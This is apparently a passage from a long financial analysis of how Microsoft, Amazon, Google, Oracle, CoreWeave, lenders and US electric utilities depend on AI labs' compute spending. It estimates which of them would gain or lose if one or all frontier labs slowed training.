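The split understates Google's position. Anthropic's table of obligations omits the additional Google TPU chips it expects to use between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. With those purchases included, Google would sell Anthropic more than Amazon and Microsoft combined. Some of the $619 billion owed to other suppliers may also pay for TPUs, as in the Apollo and Blackstone deal.

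Anthropic's filing also includes plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Having them would make Anthropic less dependent on all three companies, but only slowly, because its existing contracts run into the 2030s.

### Why backlog is a poor measure of dependence today

A backlog adds up the revenue from contracts of very different lengths, and much of that revenue may be years away. MZ (2026), who spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling Azure, and still owns Microsoft shares, explains how this happens with ordinary business customers. The salesperson and the customer list projects to move to the cloud, and usage starts small and grows as each project begins. The discount depends on the contract's total value, so the customer has a reason to promise heavy use in the final years, the part of the plan that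 nobody can check yet. The cloud company normally bills only for what the customer has used.

MZ uses Amazon's accounts to test whether the AI contracts follow the same pattern. In June 2025, AWS had a backlog of $195 billion with an average remaining life of 4.0 years, weighted by value. A year later it had $496 billion with an average of 6.4 years. These figures imply an average life of about eight years for the $301 billion of added backlog ((496 × 6.4 − 195 × 4.0) ÷ 301).

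A ten-year contract with level payments would have an average life of five years. For the average life to reach eight years, the customer's spending would have to grow by about 61% every year. At that rate, a $100 billion contract would bring in about $0.5 billion in its first year and $38 billion in its last. MZ does not regard 61% as a precise estimate, because Amazon does not disclose the mix of contracts. But even if customers had used up half of the old backlog within the year, the new business would still have an average life of about seven years.

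Anthropic's payment schedule is less extreme. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. After the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, payments would average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and then about $30 billion a year until 2045. Suppliers as a group should therefore receive the largest payments in the late 2020s. Because these figures cover all suppliers, the Amazon contract could still bring in most of its revenue in the 2030s.

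Before OpenAI's $250 billion commitment entered its backlog, Microsoft expected to earn 40% of the backlog within a year. That share then fell to 25% and has since recovered to 30%. Alphabet expects to earn just over half of its backlog within two years, so its backlog is a better guide to near-term revenue than Amazon's.

Backlog can also leave out important current business. A supplier that rents capacity to a lab for a few months at a time can earn a lot from the lab while having almost no backlog. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, out of a total compute and infrastructure bill of $9.9 billion. It paid much higher prices for this short-term compute than it pays under its multi-year contracts.

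It is also unclear how firm the long contracts are. Sean considers Anthropic's minimums some of the most reliable revenue the cloud companies have. In MZ's experience, however, a cloud company rarely insists on payment for unused capacity and instead uses the shortfall as leverage in negotiating the next contract. Since the quarter in which OpenAI's commitment arrived, Microsoft has told investors that its backlog estimate can depend on the "potential renegotiation of commitments". The contracts give the cloud companies a strong legal claim, but Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic and could reduce the value of its own shares by demanding full payment if the lab were struggling.

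### How much of the cloud's growth comes from two labs

The dispute over dependence is mostly about growth, because investors value cloud companies largely on how fast they grow. In September, the technology critic Ed Zitron argued that nearly every part of the AI industry relies too heavily on a few customers or investments, and predicted a "Silicon Valley Financial Crisis" (Zitron 2026, in *Concentration Risk*). Two weeks earlier, MZ had summarized the critics' argument that the cloud companies' AI growth can't last if most of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, because these labs lack real end customers.

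Based on MZ's estimates, OpenAI supplied between 17% and 45% of the 2025 growth in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure. The segment's revenue grew by $24.8 billion, from $95.6 billion to $120.4 billion. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, and MZ estimates that it paid $6–13 billion in 2024, an increase of $4.2–11.2 billion. MZ could reproduce the widely quoted figure of 69% by dividing OpenAI's entire 2025 bill by the segment's growth, but this assumes that OpenAI paid Microsoft nothing in 2024.

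The evidence is better for Microsoft's fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, because Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including cloud services and payments under a revenue-sharing agreement. MZ estimates that OpenAI supplied 20–31% of the growth in Microsoft's total cloud revenue, or as much as 46% on a narrower definition. The range is wide because Microsoft did not publish its revenue from OpenAI for the previous year. MZ concludes that OpenAI is an important customer but that Microsoft "would still be fine" without it.

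OpenAI has become more important to Microsoft since then. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter, or about 11% of the total. That is 16% of Microsoft's cloud revenue, up from 11% in the previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) puts Azure's revenue for the quarter at $33.2 billion, so OpenAI could account for up to 30% of it, depending on how much of the $10 billion was revenue sharing.

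The new figure also allows a rough update of the growth estimate. OpenAI's bill averaged $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 and rose during the year, so it must have been below $6 billion in the September 2025 quarter. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least $4 billion, or 27%, of the cloud business's growth of about $14.7 billion. If the earlier bill was $4 billion, the share would be 41%. Both shares are well below 69%, but they suggest that the lower half of MZ's 20–31% range is out of date.

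MZ considers Google more dependent. The bank UBS estimated that AI labs would provide 27% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026, and MZ uses this figure to estimate that they accounted for 40–53% of Google Cloud's growth over the past year. These numbers may be too high for the period they cover. Google Cloud's revenue was about $25 billion a quarter in mid-2026, and 27% of that is about $6.7 billion. Anthropic spent only about $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure across all its suppliers in the second quarter. Either OpenAI and other labs bought a great deal from Google, or UBS was counting on a steep rise later in the year. Such a rise is plausible, because Alphabet's backlog of signed contracts implies about $130 billion a year in revenue, more than Google Cloud's total annualized revenue in June.

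The AWS estimate is the least certain of the three because Amazon does not publish its revenue from either lab. MZ thinks the big AI contracts had hardly begun to add to AWS's revenue by August.

The critics are therefore wrong about how much of today's growth comes from the labs, at least at Microsoft. They are also wrong that the labs have no real customers, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. Their argument is stronger about the next few years. Anthropic would need to pay its suppliers about $117 billion a year in the late 2020s, nearly twice what it now earns, and, as Kahn points out, its own customers can leave at short notice. The cloud companies are already building data centers for that later revenue. They could do without the labs' current payments far more easily than they could find other customers for those data centers.

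### Earning from a rival

The three companies compete with the labs they supply. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models compete with Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft also develops its own models. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

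Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee, which softens its competition with Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

If an AWS customer spends $100 on Claude, Amazon keeps its fee. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $58 of every $100 of revenue on compute and infrastructure, and some of that also went to Amazon. Amazon also owns about a seventh of any value the sale adds to Anthropic. If the customer had chosen Nova instead, Amazon would have kept the whole $100 but would have had to pay to develop and run the model itself. Amazon loses much less when a customer chooses Claude over Nova than when the customer chooses a model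 on a rival's cloud.

Chips tie the companies more closely to the labs. Amazon opened an $11 billion data center complex in Indiana for Anthropic, which builds and runs its models there largely on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. According to MZ, both of AWS's largest AI contracts include obligations about how well Amazon's own chips perform. A lab that trains on Trainium or Google's TPUs helps prove that the chips work, making it easier for Amazon or Google to attract other customers and buy less from Nvidia. A chip designed for a few large customers may also be harder to rent to others, since most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips.

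### One lab slows, or all of them

Capability pacing would hardly bring these roles into conflict, since it need not reduce a lab's orders. A long training pause or a compute cap would reduce orders and create that conflict. The minimum payments would protect the cloud companies' revenue for some years, so their first losses would probably come from falling share prices and the loss of future contracts.

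If Anthropic alone paused training for a year or two, Amazon would lose mainly as an investor. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of Amazon's stake by $16 billion, but Anthropic would still have to pay AWS about $11 billion a year. Amazon's Nova models would have to win a large part of Claude's business to offset the investment loss.

Google would lose nearly $15 billion on its shares from the same fall, but it has more to gain as a competitor. Gemini already competes for many of the same business customers, and if a fifth of Anthropic's current revenue moved to Gemini, Google would take in about $14 billion a year. Because only part of that would be profit, Google would need more than a year to make up for the loss on its shares, but the gain could continue for as long as Anthropic stayed behind. Google could also use any TPUs that Anthropic gave up to train its own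 models. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has promised Anthropic further funding and can tie part of it to revenue targets. A pause that hurt Anthropic's sales might therefore also reduce what Google has to pay.

Microsoft would probably gain if Anthropic alone slowed, because it owns a much larger share of OpenAI than of Anthropic. If OpenAI alone slowed, Microsoft would lose mainly as a supplier. OpenAI pays it about $10 billion a quarter and owed it another $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September. But Microsoft might soon find other customers for the capacity, because compute is scarce and some of the capacity it rents is arriving late. Its reported profit could even rise for a while, because OpenAI might lose less money if it trained less, and Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's losses. Amazon and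 Google would lose some business from OpenAI but would gain if customers moved to Claude.

If every frontier lab slowed at once, most of these gains would disappear, because no lab would fall behind the others or want the capacity another had given up. All three companies would lose mainly as suppliers, because they are building data centers for orders that might never come, and their stakes in the labs would probably lose value too. If the limit applied only to the most advanced models, Amazon and Microsoft might gain a little as competitors, since their own models could catch up.

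| Company | Anthropic slows alone | OpenAI slows alone | All frontier labs slow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Gains as part-owner of OpenAI and as a competitor | Loses as a supplier | Loses as a supplier |
| Amazon | Loses as an investor | Probably gains as an investor in Anthropic | Loses as a supplier |
| Google | Loses as an investor at first, may gain more as a competitor | Gains as a competitor and as an investor in Anthropic | Loses as a supplier, saves on its own training |

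Google differs from the other two because its own lab, Google DeepMind, would have to slow down as well. Google would save some of the money it now spends on training and would no longer risk falling behind. But a voluntary slowdown by all frontier labs would need Google's agreement, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could join one even if Microsoft and Amazon objected.

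## Oracle, CoreWeave and the lenders behind them

Oracle and CoreWeave rent out the same kind of computing capacity as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but they depend on fewer customers and have borrowed far more relative to their size. Oracle was a database company for decades before it began building for AI labs. CoreWeave is the leading neocloud and has grown from 3 data centers to 51 in four years. If the labs' orders fell, both would still owe their lenders and landlords the same amounts.

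### Why debt and few customers are a risky combination

CoreWeave lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the quarter ended September 2026 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). Without its net interest costs of $846 million, it would have made a small profit. Its largest customer supplied 30% of that revenue, or about $1.1 billion (Sean, *Customer Concentration, Explained*, 2026). If this customer left and nobody else took the capacity, CoreWeave would spend less on electricity but would still owe interest and rent, and its chips would keep losing value. Its loss could grow to about $1.8 billion a quarter.

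Microsoft takes in about nine times as much from OpenAI as CoreWeave does from its largest customer, but it could lose OpenAI and remain very profitable. It could also use the idle chips for its own products while it looked for new customers, whereas a company with large debts may not have time.

CoreWeave does not name its largest customer, and such filings identify customers only by letters. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that much of CoreWeave's backlog comes from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Some of CoreWeave's dependence on frontier labs may be indirect, because Microsoft may be renting the capacity to serve OpenAI. Nebius, the other large neocloud, got 33% of its revenue from a single customer in the same quarter.

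### Oracle's backlog and the cost of delivering it

Oracle's backlog more than tripled in one quarter to $455 billion in September 2025, the month the press reported its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. The backlog was $638 billion by June 2026. In September 2026 it reached $664 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

If OpenAI has used little of its $300 billion contract with Oracle so far, it accounts for about 45% of Oracle's backlog, slightly more than its share of Microsoft's. But OpenAI's business matters far more to Oracle than to Microsoft. Spread evenly over five years, the contract would bring in $60 billion a year. Oracle expects at least $90 billion of revenue from all its businesses in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027.

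Oracle has to build most of this capacity before it can charge for it. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on Oracle's September earnings call, the company delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity with more than 300,000 chips in the quarter ended August 2026. That was nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. About 131,000 of the chips went to its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Oracle expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months. That is roughly $110 billion a year, more than its current total revenue.

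Oracle's capital spending in the quarter was $28.5 billion, and its revenue was $19.3 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $5.4 billion. For the full year it plans to spend $90–95 billion, about as much as it expects in revenue.

Oracle has covered the gap mostly by borrowing and leasing. By late 2025 it had more than $100 billion of debt and had signed another $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers. In February 2026 it said it would raise another $45–50 billion that year, about half through debt and the rest through shares and related securities. The leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract reportedly lasts about five. Even if OpenAI pays for everything it has ordered, Oracle will need it to renew, or other customers to replace it, to cover the remaining decade or more of lease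 payments.

Two of Oracle's planned sites, in New Mexico and Wisconsin, have raised worries about delay. Oracle told analysts that both were going well and that neither would affect its forecast for this fiscal year. But the air permit for the New Mexico site's on-site fuel cells was still pending, and Oracle was still working out the Wisconsin site's grid supply with local regulators. Even a state or local construction halt could affect sites at this stage.

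### When the customer pays first or brings its own chips

Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the August quarter and told investors that the contracts would require no additional money from Oracle. Some of the customers pay in advance, and others supply their own hardware.

Suppose a lab wants to use $10 billion of chips. Under an ordinary contract, Oracle borrows $10 billion, buys the chips and recovers the cost from the lab's payments over several years. If the lab fails in the second year, Oracle still has most of the debt, along with chips that it has to rent to someone else. If the lab had paid $4 billion in advance, Oracle would have borrowed only $6 billion. If the lab had supplied its own chips, Oracle would have no chip debt, but it would still have a long lease on the building.

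Prepayments already seem to matter a great deal. Oracle had free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion in the quarter after $28.5 billion of capital spending, so its operations must have brought in about $23 billion, which is more than its revenue. Prepayments are the most likely explanation. Oracle also expects "net cash" capital spending of at most $70 billion this year, so it apparently expects customers or other parties to cover at least $20 billion of the total.

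These arrangements shift the risk that the chips lose value from Oracle's lenders to the lab's, because a lab that buys its own chips usually needs financing for them too, as in the deal that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging for Anthropic's TPUs. Oracle gives up some of the profit it could have made by renting out the chips, and it keeps the risk on the building, which lasts longest.

### CoreWeave's debt and its ties to Nvidia

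CoreWeave's backlog grew from $104 billion in June 2026 to about $132.5 billion by the time it reported results in November. It expects revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion for the year and plans to spend almost three times as much, $37–39 billion, on data centers and equipment. It owed about $50 billion in October.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, argues that the backlog "more than supports" this debt. The backlog is more than twice the debt, but only part of it will be available to repay lenders, because CoreWeave first has to pay for electricity, staff and rent, and buy many of the chips that the contracts require. Lenders therefore depend on CoreWeave's ability to finish its data centers as well as on its customers' ability to pay.

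Nvidia owns about 10% of CoreWeave and supplies all of the AI chips that CoreWeave rents out, according to 赵's *CoreWeave警告*, a Chinese report on CoreWeave's August filing. Parekh recalls that Nvidia also rented back its own chips in a $1.3 billion deal, which made it CoreWeave's second-largest customer at the time. In the August filing, CoreWeave warned for the first time that customers might want alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and that replacing those chips would take time and money. By then OpenAI, one of CoreWeave's largest customers, had introduced a chip designed with Broadcom.

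So far, old chips have held their value better than many investors feared. CoreWeave reported in August that its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune (2026)). Oracle rented out every chip whose contract ended in the August quarter at 20% above its original price, and most of those chips were at least four years old. These prices support Nvidia's argument that if a customer fails, its chips can go to another, but they depend on a chip shortage that a compute cap on all frontier labs would ease.

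### The sell-off of October 2026

Doubts about the neoclouds grew in the first half of October, after Firmus withdrew its listing. On October 8, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 7%, Nebius's by 6% and Oracle's by 5%, while shares in cloud software companies barely moved. In *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, Moadel (2026) attributes the difference to how the companies paid for their expansion.

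On October 13, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of a $1.25 billion CoreWeave bond whose yield had briefly passed 15%. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, so investors would buy the bond only at a steep discount. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The next day CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, their worst fall since February. DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, which also rent out data center capacity, each lost more than 10%. Deutscher reports that the losses spread to Oracle, which fell 8.8%, and to two neocloud suppliers, Dell (11.3%) and AMD (5.7%).

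By October 15, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had passed 16%, and insuring its debt against default cost about 10% of the insured amount each year. According to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), that price implied a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

That percentage depends on how much creditors would recover after a default. If they recovered half, an insurer would lose 50 cents on each insured dollar, so a premium of 10 cents a year would cover a default rate of 20% a year. The chance of default within five years would then be 1 − e^(−5 × 0.20), or 63%. With the same premium, it would be about 57% if creditors recovered 40%, and 39% if they recovered nothing. Insurers also charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true odds were probably lower than these figures. Still,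 the premium was very high for a company whose revenue had more than doubled in a year.

*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes the immediate cause of the sell-off as hard to identify. It mentions rising interest rates, after an unexpectedly high inflation figure on October 14 briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. It also mentions the delayed listings and the fear that companies would have to replace their debts at "punishingly high rates". If CoreWeave had to refinance all $50 billion of its debt at 16%, it would pay $8 billion a year in interest, well over half of its expected revenue for 2026. This is an extreme case, because most of the debt does not come due at once, but it shows why investors watched the bond yield so closely.

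The neoclouds' credit deteriorated while demand for their product was still rising. A fall in orders does not seem to have been the trigger, since CoreWeave's backlog grew by more than a quarter between its August and November results. Neither Phillips and Peck nor Deutscher lists Amodei's September call for capability pacing among the causes. If a slowdown threatened demand as well, the neoclouds would enter it in a weaker position than Microsoft or Google.

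The neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN lost 15–20% of their value in a week. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that CoreWeave would not need more support from Nvidia, and Intrator privately blamed younger companies such as Firmus for harming the sector's reputation. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi and that the market for riskier bonds had nearly closed until after the November elections. Such a loan helps only if the borrower can replace it with longer-term debt before it comes due.

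CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast in November, which stopped the fall in its shares for a time. It also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Secured lenders have first claim on particular chips or contracts if the company fails, so the more CoreWeave borrows from them, the less would be left for holders of its existing unsecured bonds.

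### Who lends the money

Several kinds of investors finance data centers, usually at different stages. The table gives the typical pattern, though the categories overlap.

| Investor | What it usually finances | How it expects to get its money back |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Construction loans and bridge loans lasting a few years | The borrower replaces the loan with longer-term debt, or the bank sells parts of it |
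| Bond investors | Bonds issued by a cloud company or by the owner of a single project | Interest and repayment over years or decades, or sale to another investor |
| Private credit funds | Privately negotiated loans, often secured on chips and customer contracts | Repayment before the chips lose too much value |
| Insurers | Long-term debt on finished buildings with reliable tenants | Rent over 15 years or more |
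| Infrastructure funds | Mostly a share in the ownership of the building | Whatever is left after the lenders are paid, and eventually a sale |

One firm may do several of these things. Apollo manages credit funds and owns the life insurer Athene, and KKR owns another insurer, Global Atlantic. Insurance customers pay premiums long before they make claims or draw pensions, so insurers need investments that pay steadily for decades. A data center leased to a company with good credit can look like such an investment.

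### One data center, from shell company to bondholder

In October 2025, the press reported that JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading a group of banks that would lend $38 billion for two data center campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin. The developer Vantage would build the campuses, and Oracle would lease them to provide compute for OpenAI. The loans would last four years, with options to extend.

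The developer first sets up a special-purpose company that owns one data center and nothing else. If another of the developer's projects fails, that project's creditors normally can't claim this building. In return, the lenders to this project can usually claim only the building and its rent.

Before construction starts, the special-purpose company signs a 15-year lease with Oracle. The lease matters to the lenders at least as much as the building, because they rely on Oracle's promise to pay. Suppose the building costs $10 billion. The developer and an infrastructure fund put in $2 billion, and a group of banks lends the other $8 billion. Oracle will install the chips and pay the running costs, plus $1 billion a year in rent.

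The banks rarely want to keep $8 billion of loans that depend on one tenant, so they sell parts of them to other banks and credit funds. Once the building opens, the special-purpose company sells long-term bonds, mostly to insurers and pension funds, and uses the money to repay the banks. If the bonds pay 6.5% interest and the company repays them in equal installments over 15 years, it owes about $850 million a year. The owners keep the remaining $150 million of the rent.

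If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, nothing would change for the bondholders at first, because Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss, followed by its own lenders if the loss were large enough. Oracle might reduce the loss by renting the computing capacity to someone else.

If Oracle stopped paying too, the special-purpose company would soon run out of money, and its creditors could take the building and look for another tenant. If the new tenant paid at least $850 million a year, the bondholders could still get back everything they were owed, but the developer and the fund might get nothing. At $600 million a year, the lease would support only about $5.6 billion of debt on the same terms. The owners would lose their $2 billion, and the bondholders would lose about $2.4 billion, or 30% of what they had lent.

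| Who stops paying | Who loses first | Who could lose next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle's shareholders | Oracle's own lenders |
| OpenAI and Oracle | The developer and the infrastructure fund | The insurers and pension funds that hold the bonds |
| OpenAI and Oracle, before the building opens | The developer and the infrastructure fund | The banks, and the funds that bought parts of their loans |

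The banks face a different risk from the bondholders because they lend before the building can earn any rent. They need the building to open and the bond market to be willing to refinance their loans. A construction halt could leave them with an unfinished building, even if OpenAI and Oracle were both financially healthy.

Lenders have less protection when a weaker tenant, such as a neocloud or a lab, signs the lease itself, because no company with Oracle's revenue is responsible for the rent. Landlords therefore value guarantees such as Nvidia's for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Loans for chips carry a further risk because chips age much faster than buildings, so even a delay of a year or two in finding a new customer can cost the lender a large part of its money.

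### The $500 billion that Nvidia has not raised yet

In August 2026, Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Each of the six firms is to set up an independent platform for financing AI infrastructure, and together the platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time.

SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to* (2026) explains that the parties to the memorandums still had to complete the final agreements. The memorandums did not create a $500 billion fund or commit money to particular customers or projects. Until now, investors have mostly financed AI data centers one company and one project at a time, each with a different mix of corporate debt, prepayments, secured loans and supplier support. Nvidia hopes to make the process repeatable, so that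 lenders can treat AI computing equipment as standard collateral, much as they treat aircraft.

This works only if lenders can estimate what used chips will be worth. Nvidia can help by promising to cover part of the loss if the chips sell for less than expected. SiliconANGLE warns, however, that "independent capital is not independent demand". New lenders can make it easier to build data centers, but they don't give the labs more customers. If hundreds of loans depend on the same forecast of AI demand, they could all go bad together.

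It is unclear how many of the six firms, if any, had signed a final agreement by early December. The platforms seem to have helped little in October. Parekh still described the plan as a "framework" late that month, when Nebius was relying on a short-term bank loan and Firmus was in talks with Nvidia itself. Nvidia was also offering credit backing for shorter periods in return for a smaller share of the neoclouds' revenue.

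The memorandums may matter more for the politics of a slowdown than for the October crisis. If the platforms raised close to the planned sum, many more insurers, pension funds and other investors would have a direct interest in the price of computing capacity. For now, their stake in this plan is mostly potential.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to another. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth and finds that recent market swings caused only limited trouble elsewhere.

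The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. If chipmakers and data center operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the governments of some large economies, including the United Kingdom (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). The Bank expects the industry to need still more in 2027 and says this borrowing may be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

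The largest figure in the Bank of England's warning is more than $4 trillion, which combines the debts of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX with their commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it does not measure expected losses, and most of it belongs to companies that are far stronger than CoreWeave. The warning is more persuasive about the links between companies. The same lease that counts as a commitment for Oracle makes a developer's loan look safe to a bank, which may already have sold part of that loan to a fund.

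These arrangements also make it hard to tell who would lose from a slowdown. The Bank says off-balance-sheet commitments make it harder to judge whether companies could meet their future obligations, and could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A compute cap might well lower those expectations. A pension fund that owns a small piece of a data center loan may not know how much the loan depends on OpenAI's orders, and if it doesn't, it is unlikely to lobby about a cap.

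### What lenders want from the labs

Lenders have less to gain from continued scaling than shareholders do, because their payments are fixed. In the example above, the bondholders receive $850 million a year even if AI demand doubles and the building becomes far more valuable, but they can still lose what they lent. They want the tenant to keep paying for 15 years, and they gain little if it also orders ten more data centers.

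More construction can harm lenders to finished projects. If developers put up many more buildings nearby, a replacement tenant will have more to choose from and may offer $600 million instead of $1 billion. Faster progress in chips can similarly hurt loans secured by older chips. These lenders might therefore welcome slower building, and perhaps even a halt, as long as the labs kept using and paying for existing capacity. A compute cap low enough to leave that capacity idle would hurt them.

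Other lenders do need growth. A bank that has lent against a half-built data center needs somebody to finish it. CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders need the company to turn its backlog into revenue, which it can't do without more construction. A lender whose loan comes due next year needs new investors to take over the debt, and they may be reluctant if a slowdown has made them doubt the whole industry. Apollo, Blackstone and the other firms that manage the money also have reason to prefer more deals, because they earn fees for arranging and managing new investments.

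Lenders can also slow construction without any political campaign, by charging more or refusing to lend. In October, investors made unsecured borrowing so expensive that CoreWeave stopped seeking it for the time being. But in November, CoreWeave raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion. With less than two months of the year left, much of that spending was already under way, so the lenders' effect on its building plans is more likely to show up in 2027.

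## Electric utilities and power producers

A data center's owner can't collect rent or repay lenders until the site has electricity, and a utility may have to spend billions of dollars to supply it. A regulated utility's profit depends mainly on how much it invests in plants and lines, so it has a reason to welcome such customers and much less reason to care what their data centers compute.

### How a regulated utility earns money

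In most of the United States, one utility has the exclusive right to deliver electricity in an area, and a state commission sets its prices. The commission lets the utility recover fuel and running costs from customers, usually without a profit. The utility profits from its rate base, the value of the plants, lines and other equipment that it has paid for and not yet written off. Lenders fund part of the rate base and receive interest. Shareholders fund the rest, and the commission decides what return they may earn on it.

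American Electric Power (AEP) owns utilities in eleven states. According to AEP's filing for the quarter ended June 2026, its most recent rate cases in West Virginia, Arkansas, Kentucky and Ohio ended with allowed returns of 9.65% to 9.84%.

Suppose a utility has a rate base of $20 billion, half of it funded by shareholders. If the allowed return on their half is 9.75%, the utility can earn $975 million a year. It then spends $5 billion on a gas plant, lines and substations for data centers, funded the same way. The shareholders' part grows from $10 billion to $12.5 billion, and the allowed profit rises by a quarter, to about $1.22 billion a year. Customers pay the extra $244 million. Each year they also pay $125 million in interest, if the utility borrows at 5%, another $125 million to write off the equipment over 40 years, and the added taxes and running costs.

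The profit on this equipment shrinks as the utility writes it off, so the utility has to keep investing to keep growing. In October 2025, AEP presented a capital plan that would raise its rate base to $128 billion and its profits by 7–9% a year. It has since made the plan much larger.

Utilities are not guaranteed their allowed return. AEP's regulated businesses earned about 9.3% in early 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *American Electric Power Company, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Higher sales can also raise profit until the commission next resets prices. Georgia Power's profit rose 22% to $1.52 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its parent, Southern Company, named data centers as one reason. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Southern Company Q3 2026 Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that sales growth added only 11 cents to Southern's earnings per share, while warmer weather added 15 cents.

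### Producers that sell at market prices

Independent power producers, such as Constellation and Vistra, own power plants but have no captive customers and no profit rate set by regulators. They sell at market prices or under long contracts, and they gain when power is scarce. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. These payments rose from about $29 per megawatt per day in 2024–25 to $329 in 2026–27, partly because of data center forecasts. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of qualifying capacity would collect about $120 million a year instead of $11 million, without producing any more electricity. A new plant nearby could lower the price, so independent producers may dislike the construction that regulated utilities profit from.

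Nuclear operators can use long contracts to lock in good prices. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation planned to restart. Once the reactor is running, Microsoft, not Constellation, would bear the cost of a fall in market prices.

AEP has tried this model too. In January 2026, one of its unregulated subsidiaries agreed to buy fuel cells for about $2.65 billion and to sell all their output near Cheyenne, Wyoming, to a single customer for 20 years. The purchase is unconditional, but the sale still depended on conditions that had to be met by a deadline in December 2026.

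### What utilities plan to build, and what customers have signed

AEP, Southern and Duke Energy each have spending plans of about $100 billion. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) gives AEP's figures from October. *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan* (Lutz, 2026) and *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* (Penrod, 2026) cover the other two in November.

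| Utility group | Capital spending plan | Demand from large customers | What the demand figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | $100 billion over five years | 84 GW | Service contracts, plus preliminary letters in Texas |
| Southern | About $100 billion, under consideration | 17 GW (August 2026) | Contracts |
| Duke | $103 billion | 15.4 GW | A pipeline, which normally includes unsigned projects |

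The share of this spending that depends on data centers is hard to isolate, because one transmission line can serve a data center, a factory and a town. AEP recently raised its spending plan from $78 billion to $100 billion and attributes only part of the increase to data centers, although they made up about 90% of its contracted demand in the spring. AEP also has five times as much contracted demand as Southern, but the two companies' spending plans are about the same size. One reason is that AEP's utilities in Texas and Ohio mainly deliver power that other companies generate.

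Customers have asked for far more power than they have contracted for. In February 2026, AEP had contracts for 56 GW and a queue of requests for about 180 GW, according to MarketBeat's *American Electric Power Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

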